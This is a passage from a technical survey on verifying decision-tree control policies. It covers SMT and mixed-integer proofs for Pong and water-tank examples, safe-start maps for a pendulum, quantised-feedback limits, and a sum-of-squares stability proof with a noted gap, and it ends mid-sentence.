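Bastani and colleagues went through the losing run step by step and found a region of the state space where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in that region. The new test and its leaf bring the tree to 33 nodes. The change can also affect runs through the region that used to succeed, so they ran the solver again, and it found no further counterexample.

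The other repair leaves the tree unchanged and lengthens the paddle by one unit, raising L from 4 to 4.5. This also removed every counterexample. Each verification run took just under 5 seconds.

The longer paddle changes the game, so the second proof is about a different plant. If the real paddle has a half-length of 4, the original tree still loses from the starting state that Z3 found. An engineer who designs both the machine and its controller may be free to lengthen the paddle, just as one might widen a robot's gripper. If the game can't be changed, the tree needs the new test.

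A longer paddle can't turn a hit into a miss, because L affects neither the ball's fall nor the tree's decisions. It only widens the range of landings that count as hits. This makes it a risky repair, since any controller would pass with a paddle as wide as the screen. Here the paddle grew by only half a unit on each side, so the original tree was close to correct. The paddle ends up in the same place as before, so the two solver results together show that, over the starts checked, the tree's worst landing is between 4 and 4.5 units from the paddle's centre.

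Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair as an open problem, and later work retrains trees on the counterexamples. The person who replicated Bastani and colleagues' work trained a considerably larger tree, and Z3 proved it correct in about 38 seconds on a 2021 laptop. The whole check required fewer than 300 lines of code. The replication experiments also confirmed the misprint in the published encoding.

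### Atari Pong: robustness without a model

Bastani and colleagues could not attempt the same proof for the real Atari game because they had no model of its dynamics. Their 769-node tree takes as input the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, rather than pixels. These are eight variables, although the paper counts seven.

What they could compute was the tree's robustness at single states. A policy π is ε-robust at a state s₀ if

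π(s) = π(s₀) for all s with |sᵢ − (s₀)ᵢ| ≤ ε in every variable i.

To find the largest such ε, they took every leaf with a different action, computed the distance from s₀ to its region with a linear program, and kept the smallest result. (The printed program maximises the distance, but it should minimise it.) For a box, the distance is the largest amount by which any one variable of s₀ lies outside the box. If a leaf requires a ball position of at most 50 and a velocity of at least 1, and s₀ has a position of 53 and a velocity of 0.4, the distance is 3.

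They did this at five random states. Each took just under 2.9 seconds, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For comparison, they trained a neural network on the same variables and verified it with Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It located ε only to within 0.1, while the linear programs were accurate to 0.00001. Verification time also depends on the size of the tree, and the much larger DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

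The calculation shows that at those five states, a measurement error smaller than ε in each variable would not change the action. It does not show whether the tree wins, because it does not model the plant and so cannot predict where the ball goes next. Robustness also does not measure how well the tree plays. A paddle that never moves has unlimited robustness at every state and would lose badly. ε is almost zero near any point where the action switches, and a good player has to switch somewhere.

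Atari Pong is much harder to model than the toy. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for testing agents on Atari games, reports that fully predicting the player's paddle requires the last 18 actions. The paddle also moves only every other frame. A closed-loop proof would have to include this history in the state. *JAXtari* (2026), an easy-to-modify version of that software, offers a variant of Pong in which the paddle moves linearly, without acceleration. This variant may be a more convenient plant, but a proof for it would not carry over to the original game.

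*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) checks safety with an emulator instead of a formula. The games are deterministic once the starting state is fixed, so the researchers ran each agent to the end of the game from 30 starting states and checked every state along the way. This is exhaustive for those 30 starts. Their agents were neural networks, and 24 of the 43 safety properties failed for every agent, although agents with higher rewards tended to be safer. The same check would work for a tree, since it only requires running the policy. However, it would cover only the starting states tested, and it needs far more computation if the emulator repeats actions at random, because the number of possible runs then multiplies at every step.

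### Later tree policies in games

Apart from the replication, there seems to be no later proof that a tree policy never loses a game. The tree mixtures of Vasic and colleagues also reach the perfect score of 21 on Atari Pong, but their proof, made with a solver, covers only cart-pole.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) repaired a tree for Atari Pong by hand, though without a proof. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* turns trees into short Python programs, and one of the six tests in its Pong program used the opponent's height where it should have used the ball's. The two heights have a correlation of 99.9 per cent in normal play, so the mistake does no harm there, but it shows up in a variant in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. After Kohler and colleagues replaced that one variable, the program played well in both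 versions. A solver working with the normal game might never have found the mistake, because a proof covers only the opponent in the plant model.

Experiments by Kohler and colleagues also cast some doubt on VIPER's advantage in tree size. On the original Atari Pong, trees of equal size performed about equally well whether training favoured critical states, as VIPER does, or treated all states alike. The researchers suggest that their trees' slanted tests, or their limit on the number of leaves, may explain why their result differs from VIPER's.

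The later problem most similar to toy Pong is keeping a ball bouncing by hitting it from above. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) constructs a tree of safe actions for this problem instead of verifying a finished tree. It divides the states into 1,430,000 cells, works out which actions are safe in each, and compresses the table into an equivalent decision tree with 2,972 regions. Each leaf holds a set of allowed actions, and a learned controller chooses among them. This construction would guarantee safety for unlimited time if the transitions between cells were known exactly. The tool estimates them by simulating a few sample states per cell, so it can miss a dangerous transition. The researchers therefore tested the resulting controller in 10,000 simulated runs of 120 seconds. The ball never stopped bouncing, which puts the chance of failure per run below about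 0.05 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

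## Mixed-integer programs and maps of the safe starting states

In toy Pong, two solver runs narrowed the tree's worst landing to an interval. An optimiser can compute the exact value. It works on the same unrolled loop as an SMT solver, but searches for the trajectory that comes closest to failure or goes furthest past it. The problem is usually written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers.

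### One step as linear constraints

Give each leaf j a binary variable δⱼ that is 1 if the state is in that leaf and 0 otherwise. Let pⱼ and qⱼ be the lower and upper corners of its box, and M a large constant. One step of the closed loop is then

```
s ≤ qⱼ + M(1 − δⱼ)   and   s ≥ pⱼ − M(1 − δⱼ)     for every leaf j
δ₁ + … + δ_L = 1,    each δⱼ is 0 or 1
a  = a₁δ₁ + … + a_Lδ_L
s′ = As + Ba + c
```

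If δⱼ = 1, the M terms vanish and the state must lie in box j. If δⱼ = 0, M loosens both inequalities enough that they exclude no states. Exactly one binary is 1, so the sum in the third line equals that leaf's action.

The five-node cart-pole tree of Schilling and colleagues needs three binaries per step, and its push is u = −δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₃.

This encoding is exact if the plant is affine and the leaves are constant. The aⱼ are fixed numbers, so the action is linear in the binaries, and the next state is linear in the old state and the binaries together. Linear leaves introduce products δⱼs of two unknowns, which can be made linear with an extra variable and a few more M constraints for each product. A piecewise-affine plant needs further binaries for its own regions.

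### The worst-case margin

For the plant x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u with the tree "if x ≤ 0 then u = +1, else u = −1", write lₜ and rₜ for the binaries of the left and right leaf at step t. Two steps from [−1, 1] give

```
−1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
xₜ ≤ M(1 − lₜ)                      for t = 0, 1
xₜ ≥ −M(1 − rₜ)
lₜ + rₜ = 1
xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + 0.1(lₜ − rₜ)
```

The goal is to maximise |x₂|, which is not linear, so the solver maximises x₂ and then −x₂. Both maxima are 1, reached from x₀ = 1 and x₀ = −1. The unsafe limit is 1.12, so the margin at step two is 0.12. If the starting set extends to 1.1, the maximum rises to 1.121 and the margin falls to −0.001.

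An SMT solver would return only "unsatisfiable" for the first system and a failing run for the second. The margin also shows that the first system is comfortably safe and that the second fails by a small amount, which matters if the plant model is slightly wrong. An SMT solver can find the margin too, by bisection over many limits. If the optimiser runs out of time, it still has a proven upper bound on the worst case. Once that bound is below the limit, the system is safe and the exact maximum is not needed.

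### Choosing M

The upper bound comes from the relaxation, a linear program in which the binaries may take any value between 0 and 1. It is quick to solve. If its solution has a fractional binary, the solver splits the problem into a case with that binary at 0 and another with it at 1, and repeats. It drops any case whose bound shows it cannot beat the best run found so far. This method, called branch and bound, is fast only if the relaxed bounds are close to the true optimal values.

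A large M pushes them away from it. In the two-step example, the true maximum of x₂ is 1, and the relaxation gives these bounds:

| M | Relaxed bound on x₂ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 |

With M = 1,000, the state x₀ = 1 requires only r₀ = 0.001. The relaxed controller then gives the left leaf a weight of 99.9 per cent and pushes outwards at the right-hand edge, which the real tree never does. At M = 1 the relaxation alone is enough to prove that x₂ stays below 1.12, but at the three larger values of M the solver has to branch.

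An M that is too small is worse because it makes the proof unsound. If the starting set is [−1, 1.1] and M is still 1, the constraints exclude every start above 1. The solver then returns a maximum of 1 and misses the failure at 1.121.

*Safety Verification of Rule-Based Controllers* (Paulovič, Kvasnica and colleagues, 2011) sets each constant to the largest or smallest value that the expression in the test can take over the allowed states. This is safe and tight if the bounds on the states are right. For later steps, the maximum from a shorter horizon can serve as the bound.

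There is also an encoding without M. Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, replace all the box constraints with

p₁δ₁ + … + p_Lδ_L ≤ s ≤ q₁δ₁ + … + q_Lδ_L.

The new encoding needs only two inequalities per state variable, however many leaves the tree has. In one example, a tree splits the range from 0 to 10 at 5 and then at 2. With M = 15, the big-M relaxation allows the input 0 to have weight one third in the leaf for 0 to 2 and two thirds in the leaf for 5 to 10. In the new encoding, the leaves' lower corners give 2δ₂ + 5δ₃ ≤ 0, so the leaves for 2 to 5 and 5 to 10 both get weight zero.

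Biggs and Perakis prove that the relaxation has no fractional corner points for a single tree. This guarantee no longer holds with more constraints or more trees, and a closed loop has both because it links T copies of the tree through the plant equations. In their tests on optimisation with tree ensembles, the encoding was often faster when there were few trees. It is still an open question whether it speeds up closed-loop proofs.

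### States on a threshold

A tree that splits at 0 sends x ≤ 0 to the left and x > 0 to the right. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, does not accept strict inequalities, so the right leaf's condition has to become either x ≥ 0 or x ≥ ε for a small ε. Gurobi also satisfies constraints only to within a tolerance, which is one millionth by default.

Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, a manual page on encoding trained models, explains the trade-off in choosing ε. An ε below the tolerance has no effect. An ε above it separates the two leaves properly, but then no leaf accepts a state between the threshold and the threshold plus ε. The default is ε = 0, on the grounds that the resulting error amounts to a tiny change in the tree's input.

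For a safety proof, ε = 0 is the right choice for a stronger reason. A gap would exclude real states from the proof, and a failure could start from one of them. With ε = 0, the boxes overlap and the proof keeps every state. The state 0 may then go to either leaf, so its successor can be 0.1, as in the real system, or −0.1. At worst, the extra run causes a false alarm. The SMT encoding, by contrast, needs regions that do not overlap.

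A very large M makes rounding errors worse. Solvers typically accept a binary variable that is within about 0.00001 of a whole number, so with M = 1,000,000 a state can be about 10 units outside its box. Unlike Z3, these solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so a margin of 0.12 is convincing but 0.000001 is too small to trust.

### Two water tanks, and how many proofs exist

Paulovič and colleagues used a MILP to check a hand-written controller in the form of a small decision tree. The controller runs a pump that fills an upper tank, which drains into a lower one. The pump runs at full rate if the lower level is at most 76 cm and the upper level is at most 100 cm, and is off otherwise. The lower level must not exceed 84 cm, but it keeps rising after the pump stops because the upper tank is still draining.

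The state has two variables, the levels in the upper and lower tanks, and each step lasts 5 seconds. For each horizon T from 0 to 50 steps, the solver GLPK searched for a starting state that leads to an unsafe state at step T. With both levels starting between 0 and 30 cm, it found none at any horizon, which proves safety for 250 seconds. With starting levels up to 70 cm, it found a failure at T = 12 when the upper tank starts at 70 cm and the lower at 17.26 cm. The paper gives no running times.

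These yes-or-no questions don't show how close the result is. By the paper's equations, the level peaks at 83.76 cm from a start with 30 cm in the upper tank and 5 cm in the lower, so the "safe" verdict has a margin of less than 3 millimetres. The error in the linearised model of the tanks could easily be larger than that. The reported failure barely reaches 84 cm. If the lower tank starts empty instead, the level reaches 84.5 cm one step later, and a maximisation would have found a start at least that bad.

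For decision trees that come from reinforcement learning, there appears to be no published MILP proof of a property over several steps, as of October 2026. The work that comes closest lacks one of the ingredients:

- **The plant.** Kumar reports that earlier verification of tree ensembles, including the MILP work, dealt with robustness and sensitivity, which concern single predictions. For one tree, even that needs no MILP: Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give an algorithm whose running time is linear in the tree's size.
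- **The tree.** *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) proves with MILPs that a plant under a learned policy respects its constraints for N steps and ends in a safe region, but the policy is not a tree. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, derive stability from the largest gap between a neural network and a slower controller known to be stable.
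- **The proof.** Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, use a MILP to find a good tree policy, without verifying its closed loop.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* also uses Gurobi, as one of three solvers that answer the queries behind a safety proof. Gurobi is far slower on these queries than a tool built for tree ensembles. For neural policies, Marzari and colleagues likewise list mixed-integer programming among the methods that check one decision at a time.

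The encoding above is complete, and in the tank example a free solver could handle 50 steps of a three-leaf tree in 2011, so there seems to be no obstacle in principle. A larger tree may be harder, since the number of leaf sequences multiplies with every step here too.

### Growing a map from simulated runs

A MILP gives one worst case for the whole starting set, so a single failing state makes the whole set count as unsafe, even if nearly all the others are safe. An engineer may prefer a map of the safe starting states, for instance to switch to a second controller where the first one fails.

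Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, compute such maps for piecewise-affine plants. A start is safe if its run reaches a goal set without leaving the allowed states, and unsafe if its run leaves them. The method covers both neural networks and decision trees. The abstract promises trees with linear tests and linear leaves, while the definition in the text has only axis-parallel tests and constant leaves, but the method needs only that the closed loop is affine on each of finitely many polytopes, or cells. (A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides.)

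The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random state that is still unclassified.
2. Simulate the closed loop from there, recording at each step the cell Cₜ that contains the state and the map s′ = Aₜs + bₜ that applies in it. Stop when the run reaches the goal, leaves the allowed states or enters a polytope that is already on the map. If none of this happens within a set number of steps, discard the run.
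3. Expand the run into a sequence of polytopes P₀, P₁, …, P_T, each of which the closed loop maps onto the next. Every Pₜ before the last must stay inside its cell Cₜ, and P_T must lie inside the region where the run ended.
4. Add the new polytopes to the map with that region's verdict.

For the third step, Sadraddini and colleagues write each polytope as Pₜ = x̄ₜ + GₜP, where P is a fixed shape such as a square, the matrix Gₜ stretches and tilts it, and x̄ₜ is its centre. Applying the closed loop gives

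x̄ₜ₊₁ = Aₜx̄ₜ + bₜ and Gₜ₊₁ = AₜGₜ.

The simulation has already fixed every Aₜ and bₜ, so these equations and the containment conditions are linear in the unknowns. In effect, it has also fixed all the binaries of the MILP, leaving only a linear program. The program's objective is the sum of the diagonal entries of G₀, a substitute for the volume of P₀, which is not a convex objective.

In the one-dimensional example, let the allowed states be [−2, 2] and the goal [−0.1, 0.1]. A run from 0.5 stays in the right leaf and reaches the goal at step 7. While a run is in that leaf,

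xₜ = 1 − 1.1ᵗ(1 − x₀).

The conditions are x₆ ≥ 0, so that the first seven states use the right leaf, and −0.1 ≤ x₇ ≤ 0.1. They hold for every x₀ between 0.436 and 0.538, so one simulated run shows that the whole interval is safe. A run from 1.2 leaves the allowed states at step 17, and the same method shows that every x₀ from 1.198 to 1.218 is unsafe.

The example also shows a discrepancy between the paper's text and its printed program. According to the text, the polytopes can shift away from the simulated run, which helps when one state of the run lies near the edge of its cell. But the program sets x̄₀ = x₀, and the equation for x̄ₜ then places every centre on the run. With its centre fixed at 0.5, the safe interval shrinks to between 0.462 and 0.538. The verdicts are correct either way, but the map needs more polytopes when the centres are fixed.

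The states 1 and −1 are never classified, because each is a fixed point of the closed loop. Sadraddini and colleagues prove that, apart from such states, the map becomes complete with probability one as the number of samples grows. The proof assumes that P₀ has a chance of exceeding some fixed minimum volume wherever the sample falls. They justify this by the finite number of cells, but the assumption fails even in this small system, because the intervals become arbitrarily short close to 1. The map probably still becomes complete here apart from 1 and −1, since any start on either side of 1 yields some interval, but the theorem does not cover this case.

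### The pendulum beside a wall

The only case study is an inverted pendulum with a spring-loaded wall on one side. The state variables are the angle θ and the angular velocity. The plant has two regions, depending on whether the pendulum touches the wall at θ = 0.1. The allowed states are |θ| ≤ 0.12 with an angular velocity of at most 1. The goal region is |θ| ≤ 0.05 with an angular velocity of at most 0.5, from which a standard linear controller is known to bring the pendulum upright.

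Sadraddini and colleagues extracted several trees from one neural network with VIPER and mapped each. The maps look much alike, though the smallest tree, of depth 2, has a somewhat larger unsafe region and a smaller safe one. All the trees handle the wall well, because a constant torque is enough there. The trees do badly at negative angles and small velocities, and Sadraddini and colleagues attribute this to piecewise-constant actions. That explanation is doubtful, at least for a pendulum at rest. By the paper's equations, a constant torque of 2.5, well below the limit of 4, takes it from rest at θ = −0.1 into the goal in 26 steps, so the trees may instead have learned the wrong constants.

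The paper presents the maps as pictures and does not state what share of the states they classify or how long the simulated runs are. The only running time it reports is for the largest neural network, which took under 0.1 seconds per linear program on average. The method also stretches each polytope along the run to cover the motion between two steps, but the paper does not bound the error of this approximation.

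The teacher network was too large to verify, so Sadraddini and colleagues trained small networks on a model-based controller instead. These networks performed poorly, but their maps show failures that a single pass-or-fail result would not. One map has a thin unsafe strip inside a large safe region, where a small disturbance can turn a safe start into an unsafe one. Another has an unclassified patch where the pendulum bounces off the wall repeatedly without reaching the goal or the edge of the allowed states.

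The size of each linear program grows only quadratically with the number of state variables and linearly with the length of the run. The method's weakness is the number of polytopes it needs, because each must fit inside a single cell. Trees have an advantage over networks here because their cells are large and few, with at most one for each combination of a leaf and a plant region. But a polytope must fit inside one cell at every step of the run, so on long runs through many leaves each polytope still covers only a sliver of the starting states. Examples with two state variables are too small to show how quickly the number of slivers grows.

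## Stability: what a tree can achieve and how it is proved

The pendulum maps of the previous section end at a goal region, from which a standard linear controller brings the pendulum upright. Whether a tree could do that last part itself depends on its leaves. Constant leaves cannot make an unstable plant settle at the target, but linear leaves can. Bastani and colleagues published a proof of this for a cart-pole tree with linear leaves, although one step has a gap.

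### Constant leaves cannot balance a pole exactly

Take the plant x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u again, with the tree "if x ≤ 0 then u = +1, else u = −1". Every start with |x| < 1 moves into [−0.1, 0.1] and stays there, but it never settles at 0. A state close to 0 gets a full push, which lands it close to 0.1 or −0.1:

|xₜ₊₁| ≥ 0.1 − 1.1|xₜ|.

If |xₜ| is below 1/21, about 0.048, then |xₜ₊₁| is above 1/21, so no trajectory stays closer to zero than that for two steps in a row. A trajectory that starts at x = 1/21 alternates between 1/21 and −1/21 forever. The inequality depends only on the two actions, not on the thresholds, so it also holds for a larger tree with the same actions.

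A third leaf with u = 0 for |x| ≤ 0.05 makes 0 an equilibrium. But the plant runs uncontrolled in that leaf, with x′ = 1.1x, so every other state there drifts away from 0. A state starting at 0.01 leaves the leaf after 17 steps. The next control action moves it to −0.044, back inside the leaf, and it starts drifting again. Trajectories now end up in [−0.055, 0.055], which is better than before, but they still don't converge to 0.

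The same thing happens with any affine plant s′ = As + Ba + c and finitely many actions. Suppose a trajectory converges to the target, taken to be 0. Then Baₜ + c = sₜ₊₁ − Asₜ also converges to 0. Since Baₜ + c can take only finitely many values, it must be exactly 0 from some step on. From then on sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ, as if the plant had no controller. If A makes some direction grow, the trajectory can converge only if its state has no component in that direction from that step on.

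For cart-pole with pushes of −1 and +1, no trajectory converges, because neither push leaves the upright pole at rest. Close to upright, each control period of 0.02 seconds changes the angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second, so its magnitude is about 0.14 or more in at least one of any two consecutive readings. A zero action would let the pole fall, unless the pole were swinging upwards at exactly the speed that brings it to rest upright, which the slightest error would prevent. Without a push, a pole at rest that leans by 0.001 radians reaches 0.1 radians after about 1.3 seconds.

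### What the theory of quantised feedback adds

Control engineers faced this problem long before anyone extracted trees from neural networks. A digital controller quantises its measurements and actions, rounding them to a fixed set of values. A tree with constant leaves also quantises, because its action depends only on which leaf the state is in.

Delchamps (1990), in *Stabilizing a linear system with quantized state feedback*, found that when the measurements are quantised, no control strategy makes all trajectories of an unstable linear plant converge to zero, even if it remembers past measurements, which a tree does not. If the plant is not too unstable, a controller can still bring trajectories as close to zero as desired for a long time. Delchamps also found that ordinary linear feedback of quantised measurements makes the closed loop chaotic. The one-dimensional example has the main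 ingredient of chaos, since the distance between two states in the same leaf grows by a tenth at every step.

The achievable goal is practical stability, which is convergence to a small set around the target. Elia and Mitter (2001), in *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information*, show how to reach it with finitely many levels. Their quantisers are logarithmic, so the levels are in a fixed ratio to one another and get finer towards zero. The same idea improves the example if smaller pushes are available:

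| Tree | Trajectories end up in |
|---|---|
| 2 leaves: u = −1 for x > 0, otherwise +1 | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| 3 leaves: u = ∓1 beyond ±0.05, otherwise 0 | [−0.055, 0.055] |
| 5 leaves: u = ∓1 beyond ±0.05, ∓0.06 between 0.003 and 0.05 on either side, otherwise 0 | [−0.0033, 0.0033] |

The last two leaves shrink the set by a factor of about 17, and another pair with pushes 17 times smaller would shrink it by the same factor again. High precision therefore takes few leaves, but exact convergence would take infinitely many. The force in Gymnasium's cart-pole has a fixed magnitude, so a tree cannot use smaller pushes there.

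A plant does not have to be unstable to have this problem. *Switched control for quantized feedback systems* (Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues, 2017) considers an error signal that changes at each step by a whole-number control input plus a constant disturbance. If the disturbance is 1.2, no whole number cancels it, and the remainder builds up until the controller reacts. Under a standard controller, the rounded error then swings between −1 and 1. The paper's switched controller halves this range once the state is in a suitable starting region.

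All of this assumes a fixed control period. A controller that can switch at any instant can bring the state exactly to the target and keep it there. For ẋ = x + u with u = −1 above zero and +1 below, a state that starts at 0.5 reaches 0 at time ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and infinitely fast switching would hold it there. *Robust Finite-time Stabilization of Linear Systems with Limited State Quantization* (2024) studies how to design controllers with finitely many levels that reach the target exactly in finite time. Real controllers have a shortest switching time, so in practice the state stays in a small set around the target.

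A Lyapunov function can prove practical stability too. In the two-leaf example, take V(x) = x². It decreases at every step as long as 1/21 < |x| < 1. From a state with |x| ≤ 1/21 it may increase, but the next state is still within [−0.1, 0.1]. Every trajectory that starts with |x| < 1 therefore ends up in that interval. *Stabilization of discrete-time piecewise affine systems with quantized signals* (2015) proves a general result of this form: if the closed loop cannot leave the allowed states, trajectories from a large level set of V enter a small one in finite time. (A level set of V contains all states where V is at most some number ρ.)

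### A perfect score without stability

Bastani and colleagues first tried to prove stability for a tree that VIPER had extracted from a neural network. Both the tree and the network earned the perfect reward of 200, which only requires the pole to stay up, but neither was stable. Neither could make the system converge, because each had only two pushes available at a fixed control period. Such pushes can still keep the pole within a limit indefinitely, which is invariance rather than convergence.

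For the second attempt, Bastani and colleagues allowed any force up to a maximum and switched to a teacher based on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). LQR is a classical controller for linear plants that minimises a quadratic cost on state and action, and its best action is a linear function of the state. The iterative version, iLQR, handles nonlinear plants by linearising along a simulated trajectory, solving the resulting problem and repeating. They ran iLQR with a horizon of 50 steps and three iterations. Because it is slow, they used plain LQR whenever all four state variables were within 0.05 of the target.

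VIPER then extracted a tree with one axis-parallel test and two linear leaves, which also scored 200. The argument above does not apply to a linear leaf, because its action shrinks continuously to zero as the state approaches the target. In the one-dimensional plant, u = −2x gives x′ = 0.9x, which converges to zero from any starting state.

### The sum-of-squares proof

In continuous time, the requirement that a Lyapunov function V decreases along every trajectory becomes

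dV/dt = ∇V(s)·f(s, π(s)) < 0 for s ≠ 0.

Bastani and colleagues define stability as convergence alone. The usual definition, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also gives, also requires that trajectories starting close to the target stay close to it. A Lyapunov function proves both convergence and this additional condition.

The proof first picks V and then finds out how far from the target it works. Write f(s) for the closed loop under the linear leaf at the target, and As for its linear approximation. With V(s) = sᵀPs, the first program looks for a matrix P such that

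sᵀPs ≥ ‖s‖² and sᵀPAs ≤ −‖s‖² for all s.

The first condition makes V positive away from the target. The second makes V fall along the linear approximation, where dV/dt = 2sᵀPAs. The real plant is not linear, so the second program keeps P fixed and looks for the largest ρ such that V falls wherever V < ρ. It replaces this "wherever" with a non-negative multiplier λ(s):

λ(s)·sᵀPf(s) + (ρ − sᵀPs)·‖s‖² ≤ 0 for all s.

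Where V < ρ and s ≠ 0, the second term is positive, so the first must be negative. Since λ is never negative, sᵀPf(s) must be, and V falls. (The paper's explanation swaps the cases V < ρ and V > ρ, but the inequality points the right way.)

For example, take ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x². Starts with |x| < 1 converge to 0, and starts beyond ±1 run away. With λ = 1 and ρ = 1 the left side is

x(−x + x³) + (1 − x²)x² = 0,

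so the condition holds and proves convergence for every |x| < 1. No larger ρ is possible, because ±1 are resting points.

Checking that a polynomial is nowhere negative is hard in general, so the programs use a stronger condition, that it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) explain in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* that such a sum can be written as m(s)ᵀLᵀLm(s), where m(s) is a list of products of the state variables and L is a matrix. The search then becomes a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation that solvers handle well. It stays convex only if no two unknowns are multiplied together. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) describes how to alternate between the unknowns when V is one of them. Bastani and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing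 V first, which may give a smaller region.

The second program as printed contains an error: it sets λ(s) = sᵀΛs, which has no constant term. Close to the target, the first term then shrinks like ‖s‖⁴, while the second is about ρ‖s‖². Their sum is therefore positive near the target for any ρ > 0, so the program cannot prove a region for any plant. Even for ẋ = −x, the condition becomes ρx² − (1 + Λ)x⁴ ≤ 0, which fails for small nonzero x. Using a multiplier with a constant term, as in the example, fixes the error. The paper mentions a more general λ built from a list of monomials, which works if the list includes the constant 1. Bastani and colleagues obtained a positive ρ, so they presumably used a multiplier of this kind.

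The paper replaces the cart-pole equations with their degree-5 Taylor polynomials, because the method needs polynomials. The solver took 3.9 seconds and returned ρ = 3.75. According to the paper, the resulting region contains every state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of the target, which is 1.7 degrees for the pole's angle. Gymnasium's starting box extends to 0.05 in each variable, so the guaranteed box fills about 13 per cent of it, though the full region may cover more.

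The Taylor approximation matters less here than the linear one did in the ten-step proof. The polynomials have the same linear part as the true equations, and the omitted terms shrink at least as fast as the sixth power of the distance to the target. The true pole therefore also converges from some region around the target, provided that the leaf extends to all sides of the target, but the size of that region remains unproved. The proof also assumes that the controller adjusts its force continuously, whereas Gymnasium's controller holds each action for 0.02 seconds. Very strong feedback that is stable under continuous adjustment can be unstable when each action is held.

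For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran a method that checks the Lyapunov conditions on a grid. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region with 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume, or about 5,600 times narrower in each of the four dimensions. In 2018 they knew of no other way to prove stability for neural networks, but there are now others. The sum-of-squares method of Detailleur and colleagues describes networks exactly if each neuron outputs max(z, 0), but it needs an extra variable and a few polynomial constraints per neuron. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from the value function of a learned policy, which estimates its future cost. Value functions rarely decrease at every step as a Lyapunov function must, so the method adds a trained correction and relaxes the step-by-step requirement. Proving stability is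 still simpler for a tree, because the controller is a single linear function within each leaf.

### When a trajectory leaves the leaf

The proof so far covers the linear function of one leaf as if it applied everywhere. Bastani and colleagues call the region of attraction for this policy Ũ and then claim that the tree's region of attraction is

U = Ũ ∩ R₀,

where R₀ is the leaf region that contains the target. But a trajectory that starts in R₀ can leave it, and then a different leaf takes over. The proof for the first leaf does not cover what happens next.

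A point on a line, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, is enough to show this. The plant is ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, and the tree is "if x₁ ≤ 1 then u = −x₁ − x₂, else u = 0". Under the first leaf alone the system is

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂,

which converges to 0 from every start. Ũ is therefore the whole plane, and the formula declares the entire half-plane x₁ ≤ 1 a region of attraction.

A point that starts at (0.9, 1) moves right and crosses x₁ = 1 at time 0.11. The second leaf then applies no force, so the point keeps its speed of 0.79 and never returns. Under the first leaf alone, x₁ would have peaked at about 1.20 and come back.

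The repair is to use a whole level set of V that fits inside the leaf region. V falls along the trajectory, so the trajectory cannot leave the level set. It therefore cannot leave the leaf either, and the first leaf stays in charge forever. For V = sᵀPs, the largest value of s₁ on the set V ≤ ρ is √(ρ·(P⁻¹)₁₁). Setting this equal to the threshold c gives

ρ = c² / (P⁻¹)₁₁.

If the path to the leaf has several tests, the smallest such value applies, and it must not exceed the ρ from the sum-of-squares program.

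In the example, P = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] gives dV/dt = −‖s‖² under the first leaf. The upper left entry of P⁻¹ is 0.8, so with c = 1 the limit is ρ = 1.25. The starting state (0.9, 1) has V = 3.115, so it lies outside the level set V ≤ 1.25. That set touches the line x₁ = 1 only at (1, −0.5), where the velocity points back into the leaf.

This is an analysis of the published formula, and it does not show that the reported cart-pole region is wrong. That depends on where the tree splits. The paper states neither the variable nor the threshold, nor the matrix P, so anyone who wants to settle the matter has to look them up in the original code. If the split is on variable i at distance c from zero, the comparison is between c and

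e = √(3.75·(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ).

If c is at least e, the level set fits inside the leaf and the published result holds. If c is smaller, the guaranteed box shrinks from 0.03 to 0.03·c/e. The first program requires sᵀPs ≥ ‖s‖², so e is at most √3.75, about 1.94, and a split further out than that does not shrink the box. A split at zero would leave no guaranteed region. Bastani and colleagues recommend biasing the tree learner towards splits far from the target to enlarge U, which also enlarges the repaired region.

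It would not be enough for the other leaf to be stable on its own. In summer school slides, Johansson (2007) shows that a system that switches between stable subsystems can be stable or unstable, depending on how it switches.

The repair is standard practice for neural controllers. Detailleur and colleagues use x′ = 2x to show why it is not enough for a function to decrease on a chosen set. The function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 decreases at every step from |x| ≤ 1/2, although the state doubles each time, because V has a peak at 0 instead of a minimum. Existing versions of their method therefore solve a second program to find the largest level set inside the chosen set, then check that it contains the target.

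### One quadratic function per leaf

A level set inside a single leaf may be very small, especially if the tree splits close to the target. A larger region requires a Lyapunov function that works across leaves. A single quadratic function may not exist even when the closed loop converges. Suppose the plant x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u has the tree "if x ≤ 0 then u = −14x, else u = −31x". The closed loop is

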